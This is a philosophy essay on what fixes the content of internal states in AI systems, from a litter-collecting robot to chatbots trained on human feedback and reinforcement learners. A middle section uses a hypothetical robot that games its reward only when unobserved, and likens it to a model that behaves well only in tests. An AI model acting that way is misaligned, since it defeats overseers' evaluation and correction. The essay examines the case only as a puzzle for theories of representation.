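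The beach with 100 objects raises a doubt about this. The robot makes 13 mistakes: it takes 9 stones and leaves 4 light pieces of litter. An engineer who thinks of S as a detector of heavy things can predict all 13, while one who knows only that S represents litter can identify them as mistakes only afterwards. Williams could reply that nothing counts as a failure until we know what the robot is for, and that engineers can measure what S responds to without treating the result as its content. That seems right, but people who want to predict failures still need to know about the weight rule as well as the purpose.

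Deployment functions also can't explain why a thing is there. For Griffiths, being able to explain this distinguishes proper functions, or what things are for, from the rest. Animals have livers partly because livers store glycogen and secrete bile, but not because livers can house liver flukes. Similarly, if a museum buys the robot and uses it to collect shells, the museum's desire for shells doesn't explain why the network contains S.

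### What training keeps, and what people copy

Etiological accounts start from that kind of explanation. If some brain activity helped ancestral frogs survive and breed by carrying information about flies, the same activity in frogs today has the function of carrying that information, and it represents flies. Williams lists Butlin (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) as applying this approach to AI. On such a view, training can play the role for a network that natural selection played for the frog. Feedback preserves some internal states because of the information they carry, and carrying that information becomes their function.

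Training preserved S because S helped the robot raise the reading on the scale. By the reasoning about which link is more direct, S's function is to carry information about weight. S is then accurate for the 9 stones and inaccurate for the 4 light pieces of litter.

The Roman concrete doesn't help us choose between this account and Williams's. Builders presumably kept using the recipe because the harbours they built with it lasted. If so, later concrete contained the minerals partly because the plates had held earlier concrete together, and an etiological theory gives the minerals the same function as Williams does.

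Griffiths's example of dirt in a pipe does separate the two. Imagine a household uses a pipe to send water one way, and a bit of dirt that nobody knows about stops the water running back. The dirt contributes to the pipe's job by acting as a valve, so by Williams's second step that is its function. Griffiths denies that this is a proper function of the dirt, because it doesn't explain why the dirt is there. He seems to be right about the dirt, but a network might contain a similar accident that we would be less willing to dismiss. Suppose a state left over from the random numbers the network started with never made any difference to reward, but happens to steer the robot round soft sand on a new beach. Researchers who found this state would probably say, without first checking the training records, that it detects soft sand.

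Training is also only part of a network's history. Suppose the prototype clears beaches so well that the engineers put copies of its network into 500 more robots. The prototype contains S because S helped to raise the reading on a scale. The copies contain S partly because S helped the prototype clear litter, which is why the engineers made copies. So an etiological theory might give S a different function in the copies, one that fits the engineers' view of the pebbles.

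Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, combines this sort of history with intention. He argues that neither is enough alone. A totem pole can have the function of strengthening a group's identity even if nobody in the group intends it to, whereas the first zip fastener already had the function of joining two edges, although there had been no earlier ones to copy. On his theory, an effect is a *paradigm* case of an artifact's function if and only if

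1. people or other processes have reproduced things of that type partly because they had the effect; and
2. someone with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect.

The copied robots meet both conditions for having the function of clearing litter. Their state S meets only the reproduction condition, because nobody intends to use S for anything. Artiga's theory was made for objects like hammers and amulets. To cover S, it would need something like Williams's step from the system to its parts.

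### Functions that pass from a maker to what it makes

Ruth Millikan's theory of *proper functions* is a historical theory that gives the engineers' intentions a place in the history. In the rough version she offers, a thing has $F$ as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- **Copying:** it is a reproduction of earlier things that did $F$, and it exists because they did.
- **Production:** it is the product of something that had $F$ as a proper function, and that normally gets $F$ done by producing things of this sort.

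A heart gets its function through copying. Millikan calls functions that come from production *derived proper functions*. She also holds that intentions have proper functions of their own, which are to bring about what is intended. So the proper function of the engineers' intention to clear beaches is to get beaches cleared.

The intention normally gets beaches cleared by leading the engineers to make something that clears them, so clearing beaches is a derived proper function of the robot. The intention also led to the training run, whose function was to produce a network that would make the robot clear beaches. S came out of that run, so it has the derived function of helping to clear litter. None of this requires anyone to have a belief about S. This is another way to reject the first step of Hurshman's argument, but the intention counts only because it helped to produce S.

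Derived functions also give a better account of the shore covered in driftwood. Millikan stresses that a producer working under abnormal conditions may make a product that has an abnormal structure and cannot do what it is for. Rewarding the machine for stones is plausibly an abnormal condition for making a litter detector. S would then be a litter detector with a manufacturing defect, and it would remain one even on a shore where it never did any good.

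But a learning algorithm has a history besides the engineers' plans. Programmers have repeatedly copied such algorithms because the algorithms are good at increasing whatever reward they are given. By the copying condition, increasing reward is a proper function of the algorithm. The algorithm produced S, and it normally increases reward by producing states like S, so S also has the derived function of getting heavy things into the bin. Millikan's rough definition allows S to have both functions, but they imply opposite verdicts on the pebble. One could answer that programmers copied the algorithms only because more reward usually meant more of what they wanted. That would favour the engineers' desire, provided we may trace the history back past the rule to the people who used it.

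The accounts also differ about machines with an unusual past, such as the accidental robot, whose network came from a random-number generator. Millikan considers an accidental double much like swampman, and says that its heart would not have the function of pumping blood. The heart would have all the marks of a purpose without having one, much as fool's gold looks like gold. She also distinguishes what a thing is for from what it functions *as*, as when a rock functions as a paperweight. By this distinction, a new use doesn't give an old machine a new proper function.

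| What fixes the function of S | The robot at work for the engineers | The same robot, collecting shells for a museum | The accidental robot, clearing litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| what training preserved it for | S is about heavy things | S is about heavy things | S has no content |
| derivation from the engineers' intention | S is about litter | S is about litter | S has no content |
| deployment | S is about litter | S is about shells | S is about litter |

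Some philosophers find the verdict on accidental systems too harsh. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of older theories. The paper also emphasises the later parts of a system that use a state, which in the robot means the gripper. But the gripper uses S in the same way whether the object is a can or a stone, so we can't learn from the gripper which of them S is about.

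The bottom row of the table is a problem for the idea that the desire behind a reward function fixes content. On Williams's account, a component's function doesn't depend on the history of its training, so S would represent the same thing if someone had copied the network out of a book. The written reward can still be evidence of what the designers intended, which is how the inspector with her probabilities used it, but it isn't part of what makes S about litter. It may not be good evidence, because the people who deploy or use the robot may never have seen the code. Williams's reply to Hurshman still appeals to the designers' intentions, but it gives no special role to the ones that led them to write the reward.

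### A robot with two employers

Deployment functions let a new user change what a state represents without altering the machine, as happened with Dennett's coin detector in Panama. If nearly everything over 10 grams on the museum's shore is a shell, S represents shells there. If the engineers sold the robot by telephone, the content of S would change either during the sale or on the robot's first day of work.

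But the new owner's wishes can't give S just any content. A treasure hunter might use the robot to look for diamonds. That would give the robot the function of finding diamonds, but S carries no useful information about diamonds, so it contributes nothing to finding them. Artiga uses the term *phantom function* for a function that nothing of the relevant kind has ever been able to perform. Artiga's example is the nazar, an amulet worn against the evil eye. On Williams's account, a whole system could have a phantom function, but its parts could not derive functions from it, because there would be no success for them to contribute to. A user can therefore only choose S's content from among the things that S already distinguishes well enough to be useful.

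This limits the objection without removing it. Suppose the council and the museum share the robot on a beach with both litter and shells. The council uses it to clear litter in the mornings, and the museum uses it to collect shells in the afternoons. The robot grips a large whelk shell at five to twelve and another at five past. S is wrong about the first shell and right about the second, though the same thing happens in the robot both times. If the council and the museum used the robot at the same time, S would seem to be both right and wrong about the same shell. Williams's definition includes designers, deployers and users, but has no rule for cases where they disagree.

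Williams could say that content is always relative to a use, so that S represents litter in the council's use of the robot and shells in the museum's. This is acceptable for an engineer who wants to know how S helps with a particular task, since she has already specified the task. The claim is stranger when applied to beliefs. We expect a person's beliefs to stay the same when someone else finds a use for that person, and beliefs are useful for explaining behaviour partly because they do stay the same.

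### States that work against the job

Researchers also attribute to models contents that nobody intended them to have. Williams describes a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who could read the dates and places of events from activity inside language models. Along certain dimensions, the activity for an event fell between the activity for earlier events and later ones. For deployment functions, a timeline like this is no more of a problem than the plates in the concrete. If it helps a chatbot answer questions about history, it has a function, whether or not anyone planned it.

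A state that works against the system's purpose is a harder case. The litter robot's reward depends only on the scale, so it could take a can out of its bin, drop it back in and earn the reward again. Suppose an engineer who saw this during training would end the session, and the robot came to do it only when alone. Its network contains a state, U, that turns on when no engineer is in view and makes the robot take out a can and drop it back in. The same problem could arise with a language model if one of its states distinguished tests from ordinary use and the model behaved well only in tests.

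The obvious interpretation is that U represents that nobody is watching, and standard methods would support it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how researchers learn what part of a network represents by altering that part's activity and seeing what else changes, especially in the system's outputs. If an engineer held U off, the robot would leave the can in the bin even when alone, and if she turned U on, the robot would start taking the can out in front of her.

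But U doesn't contribute to clearing litter or to anything else people want from the robot. So it has no deployment function, and on Williams's account it lacks the kind of content that comes from having one. This is a serious problem for him, because deployment functions were supposed to be relevant partly for predicting failures and correcting bad behaviour, and people who want to do those things are especially interested in states like U.

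He could appeal to Cummins functions and say that U carries information about engineers relative to the robot's capacity to cheat. That describes how the cheating works, but it doesn't allow for error. Suppose an engineer hides behind a dune, U comes on, and she catches the robot with the can in its gripper. It is natural to say that the robot got caught because it wrongly took itself to be alone. A Cummins function can't explain what was wrong, since U isn't supposed to do anything. He could also count the engineer as a user who deploys the robot to study cheating. But then her investigation would give U its content, when she hoped to discover content it already had.

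This problem does not arise when training history is used for U. Training preserved U because it came on when nobody was there to end the session, so its function is to carry that information, and it failed to do so behind the dune. One could therefore use training history for U and deployment for S, but Artiga objects to theories of artifacts that mix kinds of function, because they multiply the senses of "function". We would also need a reason to ignore the training history of S, which gives a different answer from deployment about every stone in the bin.

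Success semantics does no better than deployment functions if it borrows the engineers' desire. Taking a can out of the bin and putting it back never clears any litter, so it would not fulfil that desire under any condition, and U has no truth condition. If we use the written reward instead, success semantics gives the natural answer that U is true when nobody is there to stop the trick with the can, because that is when the trick earns reward.

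## Whose intentions could fix content in a language model trained on human feedback?

One team of engineers built the litter robot, and anyone could read its reward in a few lines of code. Many more people help build a chatbot, and nobody can read its reward that way. A chatbot also produces sentences in a public language, so its words may have meaning even if nothing inside the network is about anything. We may therefore learn nothing about the internal states from an argument about what the words mean.

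Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot answers that the Great Wall is visible. It isn't, but most of the people who rated this chatbot's answers during training thought it was. We can ask what makes "the Great Wall" in that answer refer to a wall in China. We can also ask what a state inside the network is about. This state, T, is active when the network processes certain claims, and it makes the network more likely to output them. T was active for the claim that the Wall is visible. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether T is about what is true, what people will accept, or something else.

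### From a rater's choice to a reward

The first stage of training, *pre-training*, involves no raters. A company adjusts a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. The resulting network does not yet work well as a chatbot. It might respond to a question about the capital of France by asking for the capital of Germany, as Steffen Koch points out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). The company therefore trains it further on instructions, and then on feedback.

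In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, usually following the company's guidelines. Engineers then fit a second network, the *reward model*, to the choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and a common way to fit it assumes that

$$P(\text{a rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

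Let $A$ be the false answer that the Wall is visible and $B$ the answer that it isn't. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer $A$, its best-fitting score is higher than $B$'s by $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$.

The engineers then train the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before. If $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities of the answers before this training and $\pi$ gives the best ones after it, then

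$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\lambda},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the chatbot gave the false answer 40% of the time at first, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The exponential is then about 5.4, and the false answer's share rises to 78%. A majority of 70% among the raters has become a larger majority in the chatbot's answers.

Companies also use rewards that don't come directly from raters. A second language model can compare answers against a written principle, and an automatic checker can run a program the chatbot has written or compare its arithmetic with a known solution. Companies describe the behavior they want from all this training in public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude.

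| Step | What happens | Whose wishes enter |
|---|---|---|
| pre-training | the network learns to predict text | the writers of the text, who mostly wanted nothing from chatbots |
| comparison | raters choose between answers | the company, through its guidelines, and the raters |
| reward model | a network learns to predict the choices | the engineers, who decide which choices to include |
| written principles | another model judges the answers | whoever wrote the principles |
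| automatic checks | a program tests the answers | whoever wrote the tests |
| use | someone asks for something | the user, and any business that has built a product on the model |

The engineers on the beach knew that their rule was about grams, even if they overlooked what would follow from it. A reward model, by contrast, is a network fitted to people's choices, and nobody wrote the rule inside it. The company may learn what it rewards only by looking at the results, as OpenAI did with its goblins. If the designers' desire fixes content through the reward, we have to decide whose desire the reward expresses.

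### What feedback could give a model's states

A different argument about feedback appeals to what training selects. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of symbols after another without discovering what any of them stands for. A language model works on vectors (long lists of numbers), but if it has learned only from text, it seems to be in the same position.

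Coelho Mollo and Millière think an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and selection or learning must have kept it for that reason. A state learned from text can meet the first condition. People who write about walls have generally seen some, so their writing carries information about walls, just as writing about China can inform a reader who has never been there.

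Predicting text doesn't so clearly satisfy the second condition, because a prediction succeeds when it matches the next word. Feedback can change this. When a company rewards factual accuracy, an answer succeeds only if it correctly describes the world outside the text. Training then keeps states that help the model give accurate answers, and carrying information about the world becomes the etiological function of those states. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that being helpful or harmless also depends on the world, but they consider accuracy the clearest case.

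They make this claim only for subjects on which training has emphasised accuracy. They don't claim that the model understands anything, and they don't need it to always be right.

The answer about the Great Wall is a more awkward error, though, because the training rewarded it. If the raters' choices followed their opinions whenever those differed from the truth, feedback seems to have kept T because it tracked what raters would accept. The raters' opinions are then in the same position as the weight of the litter. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people often hold opinions because those opinions are true, so truth indirectly explains the reward. That is plausible for things the raters know about, but it doesn't explain why the answer about the Wall was rewarded.

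Even if T is only about what raters will accept, it is about something outside text, since raters and their opinions are part of the world. So this objection is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's main conclusion, but it implies that T has a content the company wouldn't have chosen. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they suggest that models may have partly "alien" contents, because they may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do.

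### Does the argument need the raters' desires?

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), read Coelho Mollo and Millière as arguing that human intentions ground the model's words by aligning the model with human goals. On that reading, the argument sounds close to the proposal about the engineers on the beach. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a basic theory of content must use only relations that don't already involve content, since otherwise it would explain meaning in terms of meaning. A rater's desire for a true answer already has content, so by their own standard such a theory can't appeal to it.

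Suppose three panels of raters make exactly the same choices. Members of the first care about truth, members of the second care only about a bonus for agreeing with an answer key, and the third is a program that looks up the same key. If everything else is equal, the three reward models will be identical, and so will the three chatbots. The panels' desires affect the outcome only through their choices, so the chatbot's content would depend on the raters only causally, as the daughter's beliefs about cormorants depended on her father.

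Wojciech Kryszak objected in a comment on the blog post that people also tune the simple controllers in ordinary machines, and that in both cases a person judges what counts as success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison. They care whether the judgement made some states last because of the information they carried, and a person, a program or natural selection could have that effect.

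The raters' minds are harder to leave out when their choices have more than one possible explanation. Suppose one panel checks every fact and another prefers longer answers. In this batch the true answers all happen to be longer, so the panels again make the same choices. If the history of selection starts with those choices, there may be no answer to whether training kept T because it carried information about truth or about length. If the history starts with whatever the choices depended on, T is about truth in the chatbot trained by the first panel and about length in the other.

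The second option makes the raters' minds relevant again, but mainly what they know and notice. A rater who checks facts only because a supervisor is watching has the same effect as one who cares about the truth. So the argument requires people or programs whose choices are sensitive to the truth, but it doesn't require anyone to desire the truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that some models' internal states can have content without human feedback. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in recorded games of Othello. It developed internal states that matched the position on the board, which helped it predict legal moves. When researchers altered one of these states to turn an opponent's piece into the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about ordinary conversation, which has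 no fixed rules like Othello's.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that training on human feedback could give a model content it would otherwise lack, since the procedure is relatively marginal and models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since many simple animals have states with content.

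They accept the surprising consequence that two identical networks can differ in content. Suppose a model that has only been through pre-training ends up, by an extraordinary coincidence, with exactly the same numbers in its network as a model that also had feedback. The two would answer every question alike, but any states that owe their content to feedback in the second model would lack that content in the first. These models differ in what actually happened to them, whereas the identical robots for clean beaches and for ballast differ only in what their makers wanted.

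### How a chatbot's names could refer

The answer about the Wall is a false English sentence, whatever T is about. The raters made it more common without changing its meaning. Philosophers disagree about where a chatbot's words get their meaning, and most of this debate concerns names.

Koch's explanation relies on Saul Kripke's theory of reference. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived for years on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama. Then a conspiracy theorist tells her, falsely, that Obama wasn't born in the United States. If Martha now asks who Obama is, her question is about Obama, even though all she has heard about him is false. On Kripke's theory, this is possible because a chain of speakers connects her to the people who named him. To join the chain, she has to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon"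 and gives it to his pet aardvark doesn't join the chain.

Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, so he needs a substitute. He argues that the intention serves to ensure continuity between old and new uses of a name, and that a model's design ensures the same thing, because people build these models to keep using words as the training text does. This argument is about what the words refer to. Koch leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything, and he doesn't discuss the content of states like T.

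In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (2025), Samuel Wheeler argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, someone could count how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, and the count would be the same whether or not the books expressed thoughts. Wheeler therefore thinks that training breaks the chain between people's use of a name and the model's, and he looks to the designers' purposes for reference instead.

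Samuel Wheeler imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, who is also called Samuel. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The general intentions that the programmers, the bank and its customers share are enough to make the name refer. Similarly, Wheeler argues, the names that ChatGPT produces refer because its makers succeeded in designing it to give true answers. He thinks ChatGPT treats names more like descriptions, and uses the details of a question to separate Tom Jones the singer from Tom Jones the hero of a novel.

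The makers' purposes could plausibly give a language model's words their meaning, but the makers don't seem to need to aim at truth for those words to refer. If a company built a chatbot only to flatter people, or only to write thrillers, "Paris" in its output would still refer to Paris. It would be enough for the makers to want a machine that writes English.

That would bring Wheeler close to Koch, who also gives the makers a role. Green objected in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that models process words differently from people. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his claim was about what "their human inventors" built the models to do, not about the mechanism. But even this much intention may not be necessary. If engineers set out to build a machine that misused every name, and a bug left them with an ordinary chatbot, its "Obama"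 would presumably still refer to Obama. The continuity in how names are used seems to matter more than whether anyone intended it.

Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier example supports this. If a page with the name "Shakespeare" on it blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it with nobody in the room, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. The photocopier doesn't process the page as sentences either, so Wheeler's point about word counts can't by itself show that a model's words have lost their connection to the training text.

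A chatbot also writes sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald explain these with a simpler machine. It changes the name in a sentence about Shakespeare's birth to produce "Plato was born in 1564." This sentence is false but meaningful, because its words inherit their meanings from earlier uses and its structure comes from the original sentence. A program that picked words at random might also produce a sensible sentence, but only by luck, like wind blowing sand into the shape of writing.

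They think modern language models are more like the first machine. A model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. On this inheritance view, "the Great Wall" in the chatbot's answer refers to the Wall because many people have written about it, whatever the company, the raters or the user wanted.

### Names that nobody has used before

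Lederman and Mahowald defend the inheritance view, then look for words it can't explain. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the reaction after the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no one in the training text had called him that. A purer case would be a model that draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and then names its parts. Nobody could have written about those parts before the model drew them.

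Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the reference.

- **Raters:** models without feedback could probably do the task too, and their new names would have an equally good claim to refer.
- **Makers:** one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced names that refer.
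- **Users:** a program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the same request. The new name would still seem to refer, though nobody had asked for it.
- **Readers:** they find this the most promising option, but it lets in too much. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounds like "rain" on nights before wet days. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word.

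If models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own, they could introduce new names as people do. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models have such states, at least on an interpretivist view of them.

Defenders of inheritance can reply that, on Kripke's theory, speakers can also introduce a name for whoever fits a description. Koch finds it plausible that a language model could do this. The words "French monarchy" and "Committee of Public Safety" inherit their meanings in the usual way, and a description containing both might pick out the bearer of the new name.

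They might not pick out only one person, however. Louis de Saint-Just also served on the Committee and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. The natural way to find out which of them Marion Starlight is would be to ask the model whom it meant, but that question assumes that it meant someone. The evidence for intentions is therefore only as strong as our confidence that the name has a definite reference. The picture is the better case for Lederman and Mahowald, because a description such as "the large circle on the left" could leave little doubt about what the name refers to. For the same reason, though, the description could fix the reference without any intention on the model's part.

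### When makers, raters and users want different things

The company in the Great Wall example wants true answers, as it states in its published document. Its engineers want a high score on a test they must pass before the launch. The raters want to finish their comparisons by the end of the day. One user, a student, wants the truth about the Wall. Another is writing a quiz about popular misconceptions and wants the answer most people would give.

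These differences hardly affect what the words mean. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" is false whether the student or the quiz writer reads it, even if the quiz writer wants a false sentence. On Koch's account and the inheritance view, the words get their meaning from a public practice that none of these people controls. On Wheeler's account, the makers matter, but they presumably agree that the chatbot should write English.

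The disagreement matters a great deal if desires fix T's content. Suppose T activates on four claims, and the second user wants popular answers to all of them. We could say that the makers' desires fix T's content, that the user's desires do, or that T has no determinate content where the two differ.

| Claim | True? | Popular? | Makers prevail | Quiz writer prevails | Indeterminate where they differ |
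|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain | yes | yes | T is right | T is right | T is right |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | no | yes | T is wrong | T is right | no answer |
| Venus is hotter than Mercury | yes | no | T is right | T is wrong | no answer |
| Sydney is the capital of Canada | no | no | T is wrong | T is wrong | T is wrong |

If the makers' intentions fix T's content, T was wrong about the Wall, as most people would expect. But there may be several makers. The company employed the raters and trained the model on their choices, so the raters have some claim to be makers too. Inverse reward design could help us infer from one reward what one designer wanted, but here several people wanted different things. We could give the company's published document more weight than anyone else's wishes, but the company might later revise the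 document and leave the model as it is. Then either T's content would change without any change in the network, or it would stay tied to what the company wanted during training, even if nobody there wants that any more.

OpenAI and Anthropic generally rank their own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on their models, and rank those businesses above users. This ranking determines whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. That doesn't mean the company's wishes also take priority in fixing what T is about, just as an army's chain of command doesn't determine what its soldiers believe.

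Letting users' intentions prevail fits Dennett's view that an artifact's users can overrule its inventor, and deployment functions would allow it too. But a popular chatbot has the same problem as the robot shared by the council and the museum, with a great many users at once. T would be wrong about the Wall for the student and right for the quiz writer. What users want can also differ from what they like. The student may give the false answer a thumbs-up, but only because she thinks it is true. A company that trained on her approval would reward an answer that didn't give her what she wanted.

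The indeterminate option avoids choosing between people whose intentions seem equally good candidates for fixing content. T is right when a claim is both true and popular, wrong when it is neither, and otherwise neither right nor wrong. This option therefore gives no answer about popular falsehoods, the errors a company training on human feedback has most reason to worry about.

The words in the model's answer about the Wall still have their ordinary meaning, so an engineer can call the answer false, find that T helped to cause it, and retrain the model without deciding whether T misrepresented anything. But she can't explain the answer by saying that the model *believed* the Wall was visible, because that explanation would require T to have a more definite content than the conflicting wishes of makers and users can give it. Selection might give T such a content, but perhaps only one about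 what raters accept. The model could then have been right about the raters but wrong about the Wall, and we would need to know whether it had any aims of its own to decide whether it had succeeded or failed by its own standards.

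## Does reinforcement learning give a machine goals of its own?

Fred Dretske thought that a creature can get standards of its own by learning, whatever anyone else wants from it. On his view, action is behaviour that thought governs, and only learning can connect the two in the right way. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks this down into three conditions. A system's behaviour of type $B$ counts as action if

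1. the system has internal states of some type $I$ that are correlated with a feature $E$ of its surroundings;
2. it learns to produce $B$ when it is in an $I$ state; and
3. it learns this partly because $I$ states are correlated with $E$.

A bird that pecks at all sorts of things might find that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already goes into a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Each tasty pellet strengthens the link between that state and pecking, until the bird eats red pellets whenever it sees them. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and that a bird in this state believes there is one in front of it.

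The third condition is meant to ensure that content makes a causal difference, unlike the meaning of the soprano's words, which had no effect on the glass. The bird's state causes pecking because it was correlated with red pellets, and its link to pecking would not have formed without that correlation.

The litter robot's state S meets all three conditions. S was correlated with heavy objects on the practice beach, the robot learned to grip when S was on, and it learned this because heavy objects brought reward. So on Dretske's account, the robot believes there is something heavy in front of it. The engineers' wish for a clean beach doesn't affect what the robot believes, so the robot built for clean beaches and the one built for ballast have the same beliefs.

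### Learned or built in

According to Butlin, Dretske's account led him to conclude in *Can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had written about learning in artificial neural networks only five years earlier.

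The claim may not rule out much. Engineers built the litter robot's wheels and camera, but S came from learning, so the robot could have an artificial body and a genuine belief. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply in the same issue, goes further by distinguishing between acquiring a state that represents something and having a state that comes to represent something. Engineers could therefore build in a state that responds to heavy things and predict that it would come to represent them after the robot had worked for a while.

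Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, raised a more basic objection by asking why learning has to set up the links between surroundings, internal state and behaviour, when evolution or a designer could set up the same ones. One answer is that too many things would then be agents. A thermostat has a state correlated with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state correlated with the season. Butlin agrees that neither is an agent, but he finds the answer unsatisfying because it gives us a reason to require something more of agents, which need not be learning. He suggests that agents might also need some independence from what their designers knew, then grants Dretske the point so that he can discuss a different problem.

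Copying makes Dennett's question harder to dismiss. In *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, Dennett (1994) describes Cog, a humanoid robot he was helping a team at MIT to build. The team expected that it could often copy what the first Cog had learned directly into its successor, Cog-II, which would then have it from the start. The engineers on the beach did something similar when they copied the prototype's network into 500 more robots. If a machine must do its own learning to have beliefs, then the prototype has beliefs and the 500 robots that do exactly the same things have none, which is hard to accept. But if the copies can share the prototype's history, then a machine can have beliefs because of learning that happened in another body, and it is hard to say why evolution couldn't give an animal beliefs in much the same way.

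Dennett uses the term "origin chauvinism" for the view that a thing's origin can make some mystic difference between it and a perfect duplicate. He was writing about consciousness, but the same objection applies to a theory in which only the first of 501 identical robots has beliefs.

### Why a classifier has no goals

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, even with the learning requirement. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each training image, it assigned a probability to every category, and an algorithm then adjusted the network to make the correct label more probable next time. Some pattern of activity in the network came to be correlated with pandas, and because of that correlation, the network learned to answer "panda" when the pattern was present. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but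 it isn't trying to achieve anything. Like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the output doesn't affect the next input. A reinforcement learner such as DQN gets only a number and a view of its new situation, which depends partly on what it has just done. A move in a game may earn no points and still be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible. DQN could learn to make such moves for what they led to, and according to Butlin, this is what gives a system goals.

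DQN's algorithm keeps an estimate, $Q(x,a)$, of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $x$. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of an error,

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(x',a') - Q(x,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $\gamma$ is the discount, $x'$ is the new situation and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimate there.

Suppose the litter robot learns this way. It sees a can in the distance and drives up to it, which earns nothing. It then grips the can and drops it in the bin, which earns 1 and ends the round. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, let both estimates start at 0, and let each update move an estimate by half its error.

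| Round | Error for driving | New estimate for driving | Error for gripping | New estimate for gripping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

In the first round, the robot learns nothing about driving. By the second round, its estimate for gripping has gone up, so it also raises its estimate for driving, which leads to gripping. After many rounds, the estimates settle near 0.9 for driving and 1 for gripping.

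The robot can even learn to pass up a reward. Suppose one can is within reach and a heap of three is a short drive away, but the robot only has time to collect the single can or the heap before the tide comes in. Gripping the single can is worth 1. Driving to the heap earns nothing at first and then 1 at each of the next three steps, which is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 \approx 2.44$. A robot with accurate estimates would leave the single can and drive to the heap.

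A supervised network that labelled photographs of the beach "litter" or "not litter" could not learn anything like this, because its error function compares each answer with a label and has no term for what happens after the answer.

Butlin also counts an algorithm that simply averages the total reward that followed each action in the past, which is closer to how the litter robot originally learned. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is more demanding, because it requires an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A robot with only a store of estimates can't do this, but the simulated bird that hunted for worms could, because it planned with a model of its surroundings. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) treats this kind of planning as a further form of agency, which we might reasonably call acting for reasons.

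Butlin's own requirement has the awkward consequence that two robots can behave alike though only one of them is an agent. Suppose the engineers record what the trained robot does in every situation, and use supervised learning to train a second robot to do the same. The mimic drives up to cans and leaves the single can for the heap, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its learning was never sensitive to where its actions led. He can't appeal to the first robot's ability to go on learning, since he thinks a robot keeps its goals after its training has ended for good. The robots differ only in their pasts, so Dennett could complain of origin chauvinism again. Butlin can answer that the rewards of driving up to cans explain the mimic's behaviour only through the data it learned from. But the same is true of anyone who learned to cook by copying a good cook, and we wouldn't usually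 say that she has no goals when she cooks.

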